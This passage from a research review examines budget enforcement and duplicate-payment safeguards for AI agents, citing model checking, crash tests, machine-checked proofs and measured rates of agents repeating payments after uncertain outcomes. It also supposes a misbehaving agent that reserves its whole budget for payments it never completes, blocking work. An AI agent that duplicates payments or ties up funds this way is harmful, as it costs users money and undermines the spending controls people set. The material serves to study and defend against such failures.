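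Model calls can fall short of the highest level because a provider might leave hidden tokens or the cost of a cancelled reply out of its usage report. The proof would then cover the reported cost but not the amount billed. *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation for an interrupted call, which has the same effect on the budget as forfeiting the reservation.

The issuer can also cause overspending even when every part of the software enforces the limit. If a company accidentally creates two $500 budgets for the same job, each can satisfy both equations while the agents spend $1,000 in total.

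### Model checking and crash tests

Zhu and Wang also used bounded model checking, in which software explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. Their main model had two agents and two units of budget, and included lost replies, crashes, refunds and late payments. The checker explored 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. A separate JavaScript program reached the same number of states, though Zhu and Wang caution that equal counts don't prove the two programs explored the same states.

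This check gives little support to the first equation. The main model assigns each unit exactly one location, so it can't represent a unit with two owners at once, which is the fault the equation is supposed to exclude. A second model can represent that fault, but it has only 21 states.

The checks detected faults that Zhu and Wang introduced on purpose. When they allowed a refund after a timeout, the checker found a few steps that together broke the rules. When they let the software merge budgets using outdated certificates and skip the test for overlap, four units of budget turned into eight.

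For the crash tests, Zhu and Wang built a prototype from two programs, each with its own database, and ran it through ten planned sequences of events. They killed a program nine times, at moments such as just before and just after it saved a reservation. A separate checker examined 313 records from these runs and found no violation. It also caught a version that refunded money after a timeout. Because Zhu and Wang chose the ten sequences to cover particular dangers, the results can't be used to estimate how often such a system would fail in use.

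The prototype did not move credits between agents' databases or merge them, the operations that teams of agents would need most. Only the proof and the small models cover those. Zhu and Wang also haven't proved that their prototype, or any other program, follows the mathematical model at every step. The proof is careful, but they used scripted events in place of agents' decisions, with no language model or real payment service, so there is no evidence of how the design works in deployment.

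A misbehaving agent can also block work without overspending. It could reserve its whole share for payments it never completes, leaving the money in quarantine. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve and asking a person to review large sums that stay unresolved.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Hand proofs can contain errors that a proof checker would catch. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean, the proof language from the Erdős tests, to check a model of agents' permissions at the moment an action takes effect. In the model, the system keeps a growing list of used permissions, so each permission works only once. The proof assumes that whoever issues permissions is honest, and it doesn't cover crash recovery or undoing actions across several machines.

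Khan cross-checked the specification of his Rust budget with formal tools, but he leaves failures across several machines as an open problem. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* proves its theorem by hand, for a tree of agents whose retries all draw on the same budget. None of these proofs gives a machine-checked guarantee for a payment whose outcome is unknown after a crash.

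### Agents that repeat a payment

An agent can buy the same thing twice without exceeding its budget. With $500 to spend, the shopping agent could order the jacket again under a new identifier while its first payment was still in quarantine, and both payments could go through.

Reusing an identifier prevents this only if the retry is the same request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may replan after a timeout, for example by changing the details, splitting the order or switching tools. *Agent Mesh* (2026) attributes a duplicate action in its tests to the same cause. Developers normally attach identifiers to operations they have listed in advance, but an agent makes up its operations as it works.

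Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat high-risk actions, such as payments, when the outcome is uncertain. They tested models from three families on 282 such actions. In 10,152 runs, the agents requested an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these rates don't show how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use.

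Single-use permissions don't prevent duplicate payments if the system will issue another permission for the same payment. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the transfer succeeds and the confirmation message gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new permission and sends another $500. Four published security systems that the researchers tested all issued a new permission every time.

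CapLease keeps a lasting record of each user confirmation and the exact action it covers. A repeated request leads back to that record and gets no new permission. The record moves from issued to prepared to committed, and only one request can move it from issued to prepared. After a crash, the software retries with the same identifier. A request whose details differ from the confirmed action needs a new confirmation.

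CapLease prevented duplicates throughout the tests, including 12,000 runs in which the researchers killed and restarted the software. This worked only when the receiving service recognised repeated identifiers. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the records, not the format of the permission.

CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written requests would do the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested it on 324 such pairs. With rules written for each tool, it wrongly treated 0.9% of the pairs as different, down from 13.9%.

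The explanation that comes with a refused request also affects whether an agent completes its task safely. In 100 tasks that included an attack, the agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to replan. Zhu and Wang's design returns a specific code with each refusal, so an agent can tell whether a payment's outcome is unknown, and it should wait for the gateway's answer, or its budget has run out, and it needs more credit.
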